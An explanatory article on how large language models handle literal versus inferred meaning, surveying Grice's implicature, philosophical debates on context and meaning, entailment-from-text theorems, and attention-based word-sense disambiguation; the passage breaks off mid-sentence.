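# Large language models and the difference between literal and inferred meaning

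## What do words mean by themselves, and what do people mean by them?

The literal meaning of a sentence comes from the conventional or defined meanings of its words and how they combine. Its inferred meaning is what a reader or listener concludes the writer or speaker meant, given the words and the context. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to handle both, because people send them loosely worded requests and also ask them to apply contracts, statutes and formulas exactly as written.

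*Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures* (Degen, 2015) illustrates the difference between literal and inferred meaning with an ordinary exchange. Masha asks whether the exam was hard, and Dan answers, "Some of the students failed." Dan's sentence is literally true whether three students failed or the whole class did. But Masha will probably infer that some students passed and that the exam was hard, though Dan said neither.

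A sentence's truth conditions are the circumstances in which it is true. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every circumstance in which A is true, so "All of the students failed" entails "Some of the students failed" (provided there were any students). "Some of the students failed" does not entail "Some of the students passed", because the first would be true and the second false if everyone failed. Masha picked up an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it.

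### Saying and implicating

The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the word "implicature". In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) ties what a speaker has said closely to the conventional meaning of the words, but understanding what was said still takes some context. Someone who knows English but nothing about the occasion can tell from "He is in the grip of a vice" only that some male person or animal either cannot shake off a bad habit or has part of his body stuck in a tool. To know what the speaker said, the listener must also know who "he" is, when the speaker was talking, and which sense of "vice" the speaker meant.

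On Grice's account, what a speaker implicates depends on the assumption that people in a conversation are cooperating. They try to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. A listener with no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating can work out what else he must believe for his remark to be cooperative. The speaker knows the listener can do this and has done nothing to prevent it, so the listener can infer that he meant to convey that belief. "All of the students failed" would have told Masha more than what Dan said, without being longer. If Dan knew it was true, he was holding back something she would want to know. So either it is false or Dan doesn't know, and if Masha assumes that he has seen the results, she can conclude that it is false.

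Whether people take "some" to mean "not all" can depend on how much the speaker knows. *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* (Zhang, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller about letters with checks inside. People were less likely to take "some" as "not all" when the speaker had opened only two of the three letters than when the speaker had opened all three.

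Suppose Masha had instead asked whether the teacher did a good job. The same sentence from Dan would then suggest that the teacher did not. It would no longer hint about the exam, but it would still imply "not all." Grice called an implicature particularized if it depends on special features of the occasion, as the hints about the exam and the teacher do, and generalized if a form of words normally carries it. The step from "some" to "not all" is the standard example of a generalized implicature. It is also a scalar implicature, an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one.

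Grice's test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it. Dan could have added, "Indeed, all of them did," without contradicting himself. A speaker can't cancel an entailment, so "All of the students failed, but it isn't true that some did" is incoherent. Context can also cancel an implicature implicitly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and Gina replies, "Some athletes smoke." Gina conveys that she doesn't know about the rest, rather than that some don't smoke.

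The test is less clear in edge cases. If someone asks "Is Tom 65 or blind?" and hears "Tom is 65", the answer both implicates and entails that Tom is 65 or blind, so the speaker cannot coherently take that back. Grice also noticed that some words carry a suggestion by convention. Someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed to a link between being English and being brave, and cannot remove it by adding something else. The test does work for ordinary conversational implicatures, though, and people care about the difference it identifies. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Barb is asked whether she is going to a party and says that she has to work. If she does have to work but plans to go anyway, she has misled her friend without lying.

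For decades, linguists relied on their own intuitions about a handful of sentences to judge how regularly "some" implies "not all". Degen instead collected ordinary people's judgments of 1,363 utterances from natural speech. Breheny, Sun and Tian report in *Rates of scalar inferences beyond ‘some’* that around half the time, people did not find the "not all" reading available. The strength of the inference also varied systematically with the surrounding words, such as whether the speaker said "some of the" or just "some". These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people make the inference by default unless special circumstances prevent it.

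People also differ from one another. Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, asked 139 Dutch-speaking psychology students to judge 20 sentences like "Some oaks are trees" true or false. That sentence is literally true, but false if "some" means "not all". After excluding nine students who did badly on control sentences, the researchers compared statistical models with different numbers of groups. The best-fitting model had three groups: 45% of the students consistently took "some" as "not all", 34% consistently read it literally, and 21% went back and forth. Students who answered faster were more likely to belong to the literal group. Both "true" and "false" are therefore reasonable answers, and anyone who marks one wrong has to say first which reading the question was about.

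### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In everyday speech, "ambiguous" covers almost any way words can leave a reader unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates several of these. A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, like "bat", the animal or the club. Sentence structure can also create ambiguity, as in Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas". "Bald" has only one meaning, but it is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

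A sentence is underspecified when it has one clear meaning but leaves a detail open, as when a woman with three sisters says that she is going to visit one of them. The missing detail may not matter in conversation, but it matters in a request, because whoever carries out the request has to settle it. If a customer orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked, a waiter would be wrong to hand it over raw, but a butcher wouldn't.

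These are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. An ambiguous sentence may be true in one sense and false in the other, so the reader has to find out which sense the writer intended. A writer who uses "bald" may have had no more exact meaning in mind, so someone has to decide how little hair counts as bald. When a detail is left open, the reader can ask about it or make a sensible guess, as the butcher does.

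### What a definition does

Writers can leave less to inference by defining a word. But definitions serve different purposes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sorts them partly by what would count as an objection to them. A dictionary explains a word as people already use it, with enough information for a reader to understand it. Two dictionaries can word an entry differently and both succeed, but an entry is wrong if people do not use the word that way.

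A stipulative definition gives a term a meaning, whether or not it matches earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given this definition, we can be certain that raimexes are rational without examining one. Contracts do the same with familiar words. For example, a lease might define "business day" as any day except Sunday and make rent due on the first business day of the month. If the month begins on a Saturday, the tenant owes the rent that day, even if the landlord's office is closed at weekends. Ordinary usage is no evidence against the clause. This is a local definition, a meaning that one document or community gives to a term. It is harder for readers to apply than the definition of "raimex" because they already know another meaning for the term.

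The lease still explains its term in ordinary words, and a determined tenant could argue about when a day ends. A formal language, such as the language of logic or a programming language, removes that opening too. The encyclopedia gives this definition of a predicate G:

Gx =df x > 3 & x < 10

If G(x) is defined as "x > 3 and x < 10", then among whole numbers it is true only of 4 through 9. In conversation, "between 3 and 10" might well include 3 and 10, but G excludes them regardless of who writes the formula or why. The rules of the language also restrict what can count as a definition. Replacing "x > 3" with "x > y" would not give a legitimate definition of G, because whether G held of 5 would then depend on an unspecified y.

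Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, falls between reporting how people use a word and replacing that usage. It keeps the uses that matter for some purpose and drops the rest. Logicians treat "if" this way. They count "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false, so "If the moon is made of cheese, Paris is in France" is true, though it sounds odd. Grice's article opens with this gap between logical symbols and words such as "if", "and" and "some". One group of philosophers saw the extra meaning of the everyday words as a defect that an ideal language would cure. Their opponents answered that people can know what an expression means without having a precise definition of it. Grice thought both sides were mostly wrong about the facts. On this view, "some" can mean "at least one", as the logician's symbol does, and listeners infer "not all" from the conversation.

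### Is there a literal meaning without context?

In Grice's account, a speaker must say something definite before implicating anything more. Philosophers disagree about how much of that definite content the words supply on their own.

In *Literal Meaning*, Recanati calls the dominant position Literalism. It holds that sentences have truth conditions independently of what the speaker means by them. Recanati defends the rival view, Contextualism, which holds that a sentence expresses a determinate content only when someone uses it to perform a speech act, such as asserting or promising. Both sides accept that "I am French" says different things depending on the speaker, because the word "I" leaves a slot for context to fill. Minimalists, the strictest literalists, hold that context affects what is said only by filling such slots.

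Recanati argues against the minimalists by applying their rule to everyday sentences. Someone offered food replies, "I've had breakfast." By the minimalist rule, the reply is true even if the speaker has had breakfast only once, twenty years ago. By the same rule, a mother who tells a child with a small cut, "You are not going to die," has literally said that the child is immortal. Recanati also argues that "It's raining" doesn't require a place, though it may seem to. He imagines a country after a long drought, with rain detectors everywhere wired to a single bell. When the bell rings, a weatherman in the next room shouts "It's raining!" before anyone knows where, and what he shouts is true if it is raining anywhere. By the minimalist rule, then, "It's raining" never literally says more than that it is raining somewhere. Recanati sees no use for literal truth conditions so far from anything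 speakers intend or listeners understand, and he treats what is said as one part of what the speaker means.

In *A Tall Tale*, Cappelen and Lepore accept that "Rudolf has had breakfast" is true just in case Rudolf has had breakfast, with nothing added by context. On their view, only a short list of words, such as "I", "here", "now" and "that", depends on context, and they offer tests for which words belong on it. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich cannot report this with "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because "I" would then refer to Rich. But if someone looking at giraffes says "Rudolf is tall", a person who doesn't know that Rudolf is a giraffe can correctly report that the speaker said Rudolf is tall. It can also be true to say that Mount Everest, the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building are all tall. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that "tall", unlike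 "I", does not change its meaning with context. They attribute the impression that it does to speech acts. A single utterance asserts indefinitely many things besides its minimal content, so impressions of what somebody asserted are a poor guide to what the sentence means.

They admit that "it often feels as if we have only opponents". When asked what it takes to be tall without comparison to anything else, they reply that this is a question for metaphysics and that a theory of meaning need not answer it. This reply protects the theory but gives little help to a reader who has to decide whether a particular person counts as tall.

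The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* describes two problems for contextualists. If context can freely add to what a sentence says, it is unclear why nobody can use "Everyone likes Sally" to say that everyone likes Sally and her mother. And if no convention governs the additions, it is unclear what would make a use of words incorrect. The philosopher Jason Stanley, who raised the puzzle about Sally, belongs to a middle camp that looks for hidden slots in the grammar, such as a place for "rain" or a comparison class for "tall". Charles Travis and others take the most extreme position, denying that words have conventional meanings at all. They can point to the difficulty of finding one meaning of "red" that fits red hair, red apples and red lights.

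For most purposes, the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Recanati agrees that words constrain what a speaker can say with them. A speaker can't use "I am French" to say that kangaroos have tails, although with enough background they might implicate it. The two sides disagree about whether that constraint amounts to a full set of truth conditions. Their disagreement is also limited to natural language. The contextualist examples all bear on the ordinary words in a lease, but none applies to G, whose truth conditions are stipulated.

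### What a language model is

Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that the way the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, represents each word in its context suggests a new position in this debate. To run such a model, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model then computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

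The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, which developers set by training. In the first and longest stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each token from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero when p is 1 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. No step in this procedure specifies what any word refers to, and whether a model can learn meaning from text alone is disputed.

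After this stage, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. They give it examples of requests with good answers, and they also have it produce its own answers. People or automatic checks score these answers, and the developers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

When someone uses a trained model, its context is the text in the prompt: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user supplied, and the part of the answer already written. Many models also accept images or sound. Masha could see Dan's face and knew whether he had marked the exams, but a model has such facts only if its input or training supplies them. A lease's definition of "business day" enters the context as tokens like any other, while the ordinary use of the phrase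 has already shaped the model's parameters.

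## Can a system trained only on text learn literal meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn what the text means. They were objecting to how researchers and journalists talked about models such as BERT and GPT-2, which by then did well on many language tests.

Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding means working out i from e. Each expression also has a conventional meaning, close to its literal meaning, which stays the same on every occasion and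 helps the listener work out the intent. They don't commit to an account of what conventional meanings are, but they require them to connect to the world somehow, for example by letting us test whether a sentence is true. They argue that text alone does not contain enough information to learn either the intents or the conventional meanings.

### The octopus

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

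The octopus can handle small talk, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But it may have noticed that these words turn up in the same places as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that B wrote the message and supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

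Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the question about the bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, which counts against the expectation that a system without meaning would soon be detected. But it doesn't refute the argument, because developers no longer train chatbots on form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailments. After the first stage of training, developers also use human ratings and automatic checks, which add information that plain text lacks.

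The line between form and everything else is hard to draw, though. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then has to run a program. They mean the task to be plainly unfair, because the model has never seen a program's inputs and outputs. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That seems too strict. If a test checks that square(3) equals 9, a model that has to predict the "9" can lower its penalty by working out what the function returns, even if nobody has told it what a test is.

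They also point out that children don't learn language just by overhearing it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. This is good evidence about children, but a different kind of learner might extract more from the same material. Whether the material contains that information is partly a mathematical question.

### How entailment shows up in text

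People choose what to write partly by what is true and what is worth saying, so meaning affects which sentences appear together. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who says "I have two cats." This person is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but could add "One is orange." Merrill and two co-authors had already turned this old idea into a theorem in 2022.

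The theorem starts with a set of possible worlds, each with some probability, and a set of sentences, each true or false in each world. A speaker knows which world she is in. At every step she picks at random among the sentences that are true there, with equal probability, until she picks a special end-of-text symbol, which counts as a sentence that is true in every world. She never lies, but she makes no effort to be informative. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, averaged over the worlds. A perfect language model of her texts would give exactly these probabilities, though it would never see the worlds. The theorem is that x entails y exactly when

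p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with one cat and the other with two. The speaker can say "at least one cat", say "at least two cats", or stop. In the one-cat world only the first sentence and the end-of-text symbol are true, so she picks each with probability 1/2. In the two-cat world all three are true, and each has probability 1/3. To find out whether "at least two" entails "at least one", we compare two probabilities:

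p("at least two", "at least one") = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18

p("at least two", "at least two") = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18

The 1/2 is the probability of the two-cat world. The one-cat world contributes nothing, because "at least two" is false there. The two numbers match, so the entailment holds. In the other direction they don't:

p("at least one", "at least two") = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18

p("at least one", "at least one") = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 13/72

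If n sentences are true in a world and x is one of them, the speaker says x twice with probability 1/n². She says x and then y with the same probability if y is also true there, and never if y is false. Worlds where x is true and y is false therefore add to p(xx) but not to p(xy), while all other worlds add equally to both. So the two probabilities are equal exactly when there are no worlds where x is true and y is false, which is the definition of x entailing y. In the example, the gap is 13/72 − 1/18 = 1/8, which is the contribution of the one-cat world.

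### Speakers who try to be informative

Nobody talks like this speaker, who is as happy to repeat herself as to say something new. A second theorem replaces her with one who roughly follows Grice's maxims. After saying x in world w, she says y with a probability proportional to

exp(information that y adds after x in w − cost of y)

False sentences score badly on information and long ones are costly. The test now has to allow for the fact that some sentences are cheaper than others. Writing $ for the end-of-text symbol, x entails y when

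p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Once the speaker has said y, neither repeating it nor stopping gives the listener new information, so the ratio on the right depends only on the effort of producing y and $. If x entails y, then y is just as uninformative after x, and the two ratios are equal. The test therefore checks whether y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

The original theorem also included the converse, that the two ratios match only if x entails y. Merrill and colleagues report that this was incorrect, because the ratios can also match when y almost contradicts x. In the few worlds where y is still possible, it is very informative, and this can make up for its absence everywhere else.

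The theorems rely on several other idealizations. They assume that every sentence is definitely true or false in each world, which contextualists such as Recanati deny for ordinary sentences. They also assume that speakers want only to inform, that listeners take in everything the first time, and that the model's probabilities are exactly right, even for pairs of sentences that people hardly ever write.

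Counting how often sentences occur won't give good enough probabilities. The 2022 team estimated that counting four-word sentences would require about 10^10 training sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would require about 10^17, or ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had. A model that generalizes could need less text. In a toy language with three worlds and seven sentences, a simple model that predicted each sentence from the previous two separated entailments from other pairs better than raw counts did. But the test also needs p(yy), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. Since this almost never happens, ordinary training does little to improve a model's estimate of it.

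### Testing the theorem on real text

Merrill and colleagues then tried the second theorem on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They took four collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailments or not, and calculated a score for each pair from the model's probabilities:

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theorem, entailed pairs should score about zero and other pairs should generally score higher. The scores separated the two groups better than chance on all four collections, but in the opposite direction, with entailed pairs tending to score higher. Models that were better at predicting text also separated the pairs better. Across saved versions of one model from different points in its training, performance on three of the collections rose sharply at around a billion tokens.

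Which score worked better also varied with the construction tested. The reversed score worked better for "all" and "some", while the original worked better for entailments that depend on "and" and "or".

To find out why, the researchers searched ordinary writing for redundant sentences, meaning sentences already entailed by the five before them. For example, one restaurant reviewer complained of a lemon in the beer, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." The researchers used two automatic classifiers to find these sentences and checked the results by hand. About 0.24% of the sentences in their Wikipedia sample were redundant, as were 1.88% in a news sample. They calculated that a speaker like the one in the theorem would write such a sentence at most about once in 100,000 times. Of the redundant sentences, 44% repeated something and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

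The reversed result doesn't seem to come from people repeating themselves in case the listener missed something, because it persisted in a version of the test that accounted for this. Merrill and colleagues think a more promising explanation is that writers often give their reasons before stating a conclusion, which makes an entailed sentence more likely to come next. They have not worked out why "and" and "or" behave differently, and they accept that errors in the models' probabilities might cause the reversal.

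These results make it hard to argue that text carries no information about conventional meaning, but they don't show that a model can identify entailments from text alone. The researchers needed labelled pairs to find out whether a high or low score indicated entailment, and the theorem had predicted the opposite of what they found. Word overlap may also explain part of the success. One of the collections was MNLI, and Bender and Koller cite earlier work in which BERT did well on MNLI by relying on words that the two sentences shared, but fell below chance on pairs that made this strategy fail. A model may also assign a higher probability to a sentence that reuses words from the one before. Merrill and colleagues compared their score with one based on sentence length, which would not rule this out. The newest model they tested dates from 2023. The test also uses only a model's probabilities,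 so it doesn't show how well the model would do if asked directly whether one sentence entails another.

### Is it enough to know what follows from what?

Even a perfect entailment test would not reveal what words refer to. In the calculation about the cats, all the probabilities would be the same if every text said "coconut" instead of "cat". A system that knew only these probabilities could learn that "at least two" entails "at least one", but not what there were two of. So the theorems fully answer Bender and Koller only if meaning is nothing more than entailment.

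Some philosophers hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. This view works best for logical words. Arguably, to mean "and" by a word is to be ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". If a model uses "and" by these rules, it means what we mean by the word. Piantadosi and Hill defended language models with a similar argument in 2022.

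Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, extend the idea to language models in general. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that meaning lies in the inferences a community treats as correct, rather than in a match between words and things. They argue that this account suits models because it doesn't require them to have intentions or any contact with the world. They reject the rival view, that meaning consists of truth conditions, partly because it would make models' output meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This reason assumes the point in dispute, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks the output is meaningless.

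A term's role in reasoning matters a great deal when the term has an exact definition. From the definition of "business day" in the lease discussed earlier, a system with no experience of renting can work out that rent is due on a Saturday if the month begins on one, but it has to be told which day the month begins on.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, Durt distinguishes "co-text", the text around a word, from "context", which also includes the situation, people's behaviour and the world they live in. A system trained only on text has only co-text to learn from. Durt uses the distinction against the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who argued that models learn meanings because they learn how words are connected. Manning's example was the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. People who have never seen or heard one still learn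 something about the word if they are told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt agrees, but says this is only because they already know what some of the other words mean. If they knew those words only through their relations to other words, the comparison would not help.

This objection holds for what "shehnai" refers to, but it doesn't rule out learning entailments. Given enough texts by the truthful speaker, someone who knew none of her words could still work out which of her sentences entailed which. Durt also rejects the view that models merely parrot people. He argues that co-text makes up for missing context remarkably well, because people wrote the text while making sense of the world. In the earlier example, Masha knows whether Dan has seen the exam results. A model that reads only "Some of the students failed" lacks that information, but one more sentence could supply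 it.

### Borrowing meaning from a community

Other philosophers think a model can use words meaningfully without having worked out what they refer to. According to semantic externalism, what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how other people have used it. Mandelkern and Linzen applied this to language models with an example about a student, Lucy, who first reads about the mathematician Peano on an unreliable website, which says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false, since Gödel proved it. She knows nothing true about Peano, but her claim is still about him because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models get their words from people in the same way, since the text they train on is made up of words that people have used meaningfully.

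Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, develops this with a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans between producers and consumers of a name. Producers have met the person or seen the thing named and can add to what the community knows, while consumers rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On this account, models are consumers of every name they use. They depend on people for the link between words and the world, as Bender and Koller would insist, but so do we when we talk about Aristotle, and we still refer to him.

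Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory, in which a word has meaning because people keep reproducing it for the job it does between speaker and hearer. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", the marks aren't there because of that job, so they mean nothing. A model produces a word because it learned from training when and why people used it. Grindrod denies that this is true of a very simple model that uses only the previous word. It is therefore unclear how much a model has to learn before its words have meaning. He also accepts that the explanation works differently for models than for people.

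If the externalists are right, a model's sentences have the literal meaning that English gives them. But this doesn't make the model a reliable guide to that meaning. Lucy, for example, refers to Peano but is still wrong about him. Local definitions also raise a problem, because the lease gives "business day" a different meaning from the one its history in English supports. Similarly, the philosopher Saul Kripke noted that if I call my pet aardvark "Napoleon", I am no longer using the name as other people do, because I don't intend to. When a model answers a question about the lease, something has to determine whether its "business day" has the usual meaning or the lease's. Grindrod mentions one proposal that doesn't rely on intentions, in which the conversation that follows can determine what a word referred to.

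### Does meaning need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a system can't learn literal meaning without intentions. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples about ambiguity. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Even so, most of us would judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, regardless of what was in the window or how her audience understood her. Intentions also determine who "she" refers to and how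 tall someone must be to count as "tall." They argue that even unambiguous words need a speaker who means them as English, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. These intentions can be implicit. Sita doesn't need to think about conventions, but she does need to speak as she does because of what she believes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a chatbot's answer seems to mean something because readers treat it as if a competent English speaker had written it. They call the result "ersatz meaning". They see nothing wrong with reading chatbots this way, and think we can gain knowledge from it. For example, someone who asks which mammals can fly and reads that a bat can will sensibly take "bat" to mean the animal.

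Grindrod answers the first premise with an argument from the philosopher Emma Borg. People may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses a convention needs the same intentions each time. This seems right for words with one settled meaning. It is less convincing for "bat", where the conventions allow two meanings and something else has to determine which one is meant.

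The case for the second premise has weaknesses too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, so any intentions they had would be about tokens. But that describes only the first stage. Later, developers reward whole answers, partly for being true. Grindrod reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière think this could give a model's states a function that involves the world. Grindrod disagrees, because models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without it and it would be odd if such a minor step made the difference. But developers now rely on this training much more heavily, so it is harder to call it minor.

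Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They argue that if the texts had the same statistical patterns, a model would learn exactly the same thing from them, so it can't be responding to meaning. The example works for reference, just as swapping "cat" for "coconut" did. But some changes in meaning would also change the texts. If English* speakers swapped the meanings of "some" and "all" and still tried to be truthful and informative, they would combine sentences differently. A model could never detect a change in meaning that left people's patterns of writing the same.

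Lastly, they argue that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or baseball, so nothing in the model could determine which meaning applies. That is true of the list the model starts with, but as Grindrod explains, a transformer then replaces it, layer by layer, with new lists that depend on the words around "bat".

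## How does a language model pick the sense of a word from its context?

A transformer starts with the same list of numbers, or vector, for every use of a word such as "bat" or "bank", apart from information about the word's position in the text. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that if a model's later vectors for "current" differ between an article on electricity and one on oceans, the difference must come from the surrounding text.

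A word's starting vector already reflects all the ways people use the word, because training sets it along with the model's other parameters. Grindrod looked up which words have starting vectors close to that of "rock" in BERT, and found "stone", "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop" and "punk". The vector for "rock" lies somewhere between geology and music, and the rest of the model has to move it towards one or the other.

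### How attention moves the vector

The model does this mainly through attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. At every layer, the model computes three new vectors from each token's current one: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it receives. In symbols, a token with query q gives token j the weight

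wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

and receives the weighted sum

Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The exponentials turn the scores q · kⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries.

Suppose a toy model processes "The steep bank". Its queries and keys are single numbers, so d = 1. The vector for "bank" has two entries, the first for land and the second for money, and starts at (1, 1). The query for "bank" is 1.

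| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| steep | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| bank | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum is 0.67 × (3, 0), or about (2, 0). The model adds this to the vector for "bank", which moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1). In "The savings bank", if "savings" had the same key as "steep" but the value (0, 3), "bank" would move to (1, 3) instead.

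Researchers often measure how far apart two such vectors are by their cosine distance:

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The two uses of "bank" start at a distance of 0 and end at 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

In a real model, vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom has such a simple meaning. Each layer runs many of these calculations in parallel, in separate attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. The model combines the heads' results and puts them through another small network before the next layer repeats the process. Training sets the numbers that turn vectors into queries, keys and values. Nobody programs a head to respond to words like "steep", so researchers have to find out what each head does after training.

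Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that pick out the word that settles a sense. They tested the Pythia family of models on sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". One head in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, gave an average weight of 0.76 to the deciding word when it processed the ambiguous one. But the deciding word always came immediately before the noun, so the head might simply favour the previous word. To check, they tried putting "kind of" between the two words, and using a verb as the clue instead. The heads in the smallest model worked poorly after such changes, but several heads in a model with 410 million parameters still gave weight to the clue. Disabling the heads they had identified made the models worse at telling senses apart, especially the smallest one.

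### Reading from left to right

In the toy example, the clue came before "bank", but it can also come after. This matters because models that predict the next token, including those behind chatbots, let each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so it can't affect the hidden state of "bank", which is its vector at a given layer. At every layer, that hidden state is exactly the same as in "The bank of England raised interest rates", because the only word before "bank" in both sentences is "The".

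The model can still work out the sense, because the hidden states of "river", "was" and "muddy" can all draw on that of "bank", and so can any answer the model then writes. Similarly, a definition at the end of a contract can't change the hidden states of the term's earlier uses, but it can affect an answer that comes after both. In BERT and its improved version, RoBERTa, a word's hidden state can also draw on later words, because these models process text in both directions at once.

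### Where in the model the senses separate

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through every layer of three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion) and Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion). They used homonyms, which have unrelated senses, like "bank", and words with a newer sense that grew out of an older one, like "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. Depending on the model, they used 156 to 167 sentence pairs for the homonyms and 86 to 94 for the words with related senses.

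At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states and how much the model's predictions of the next token differed. Normally only the last layer yields a prediction. To get one from an earlier layer, they applied the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities, to that layer's hidden state. This technique is known as the logit lens. They then compared the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

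D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t. It is 0 if the predictions are identical, and large if tokens that are likely in one context are very unlikely in the other.

A second experiment, called activation patching, tested whether the hidden states affect the output. The researchers ran a model on "The steep bank holds the water" and copied the hidden state of "bank" at one layer. They then ran the model on "The local bank holds my money", replaced the hidden state of "bank" at that layer with the copy, and let the remaining layers finish. If the copied state carries the sense, the model should now predict what it would have predicted after "steep bank". They counted how many of its ten most likely next tokens matched, and repeated the swap in the other direction. The results for homonyms follow, with distances given as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other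 two.

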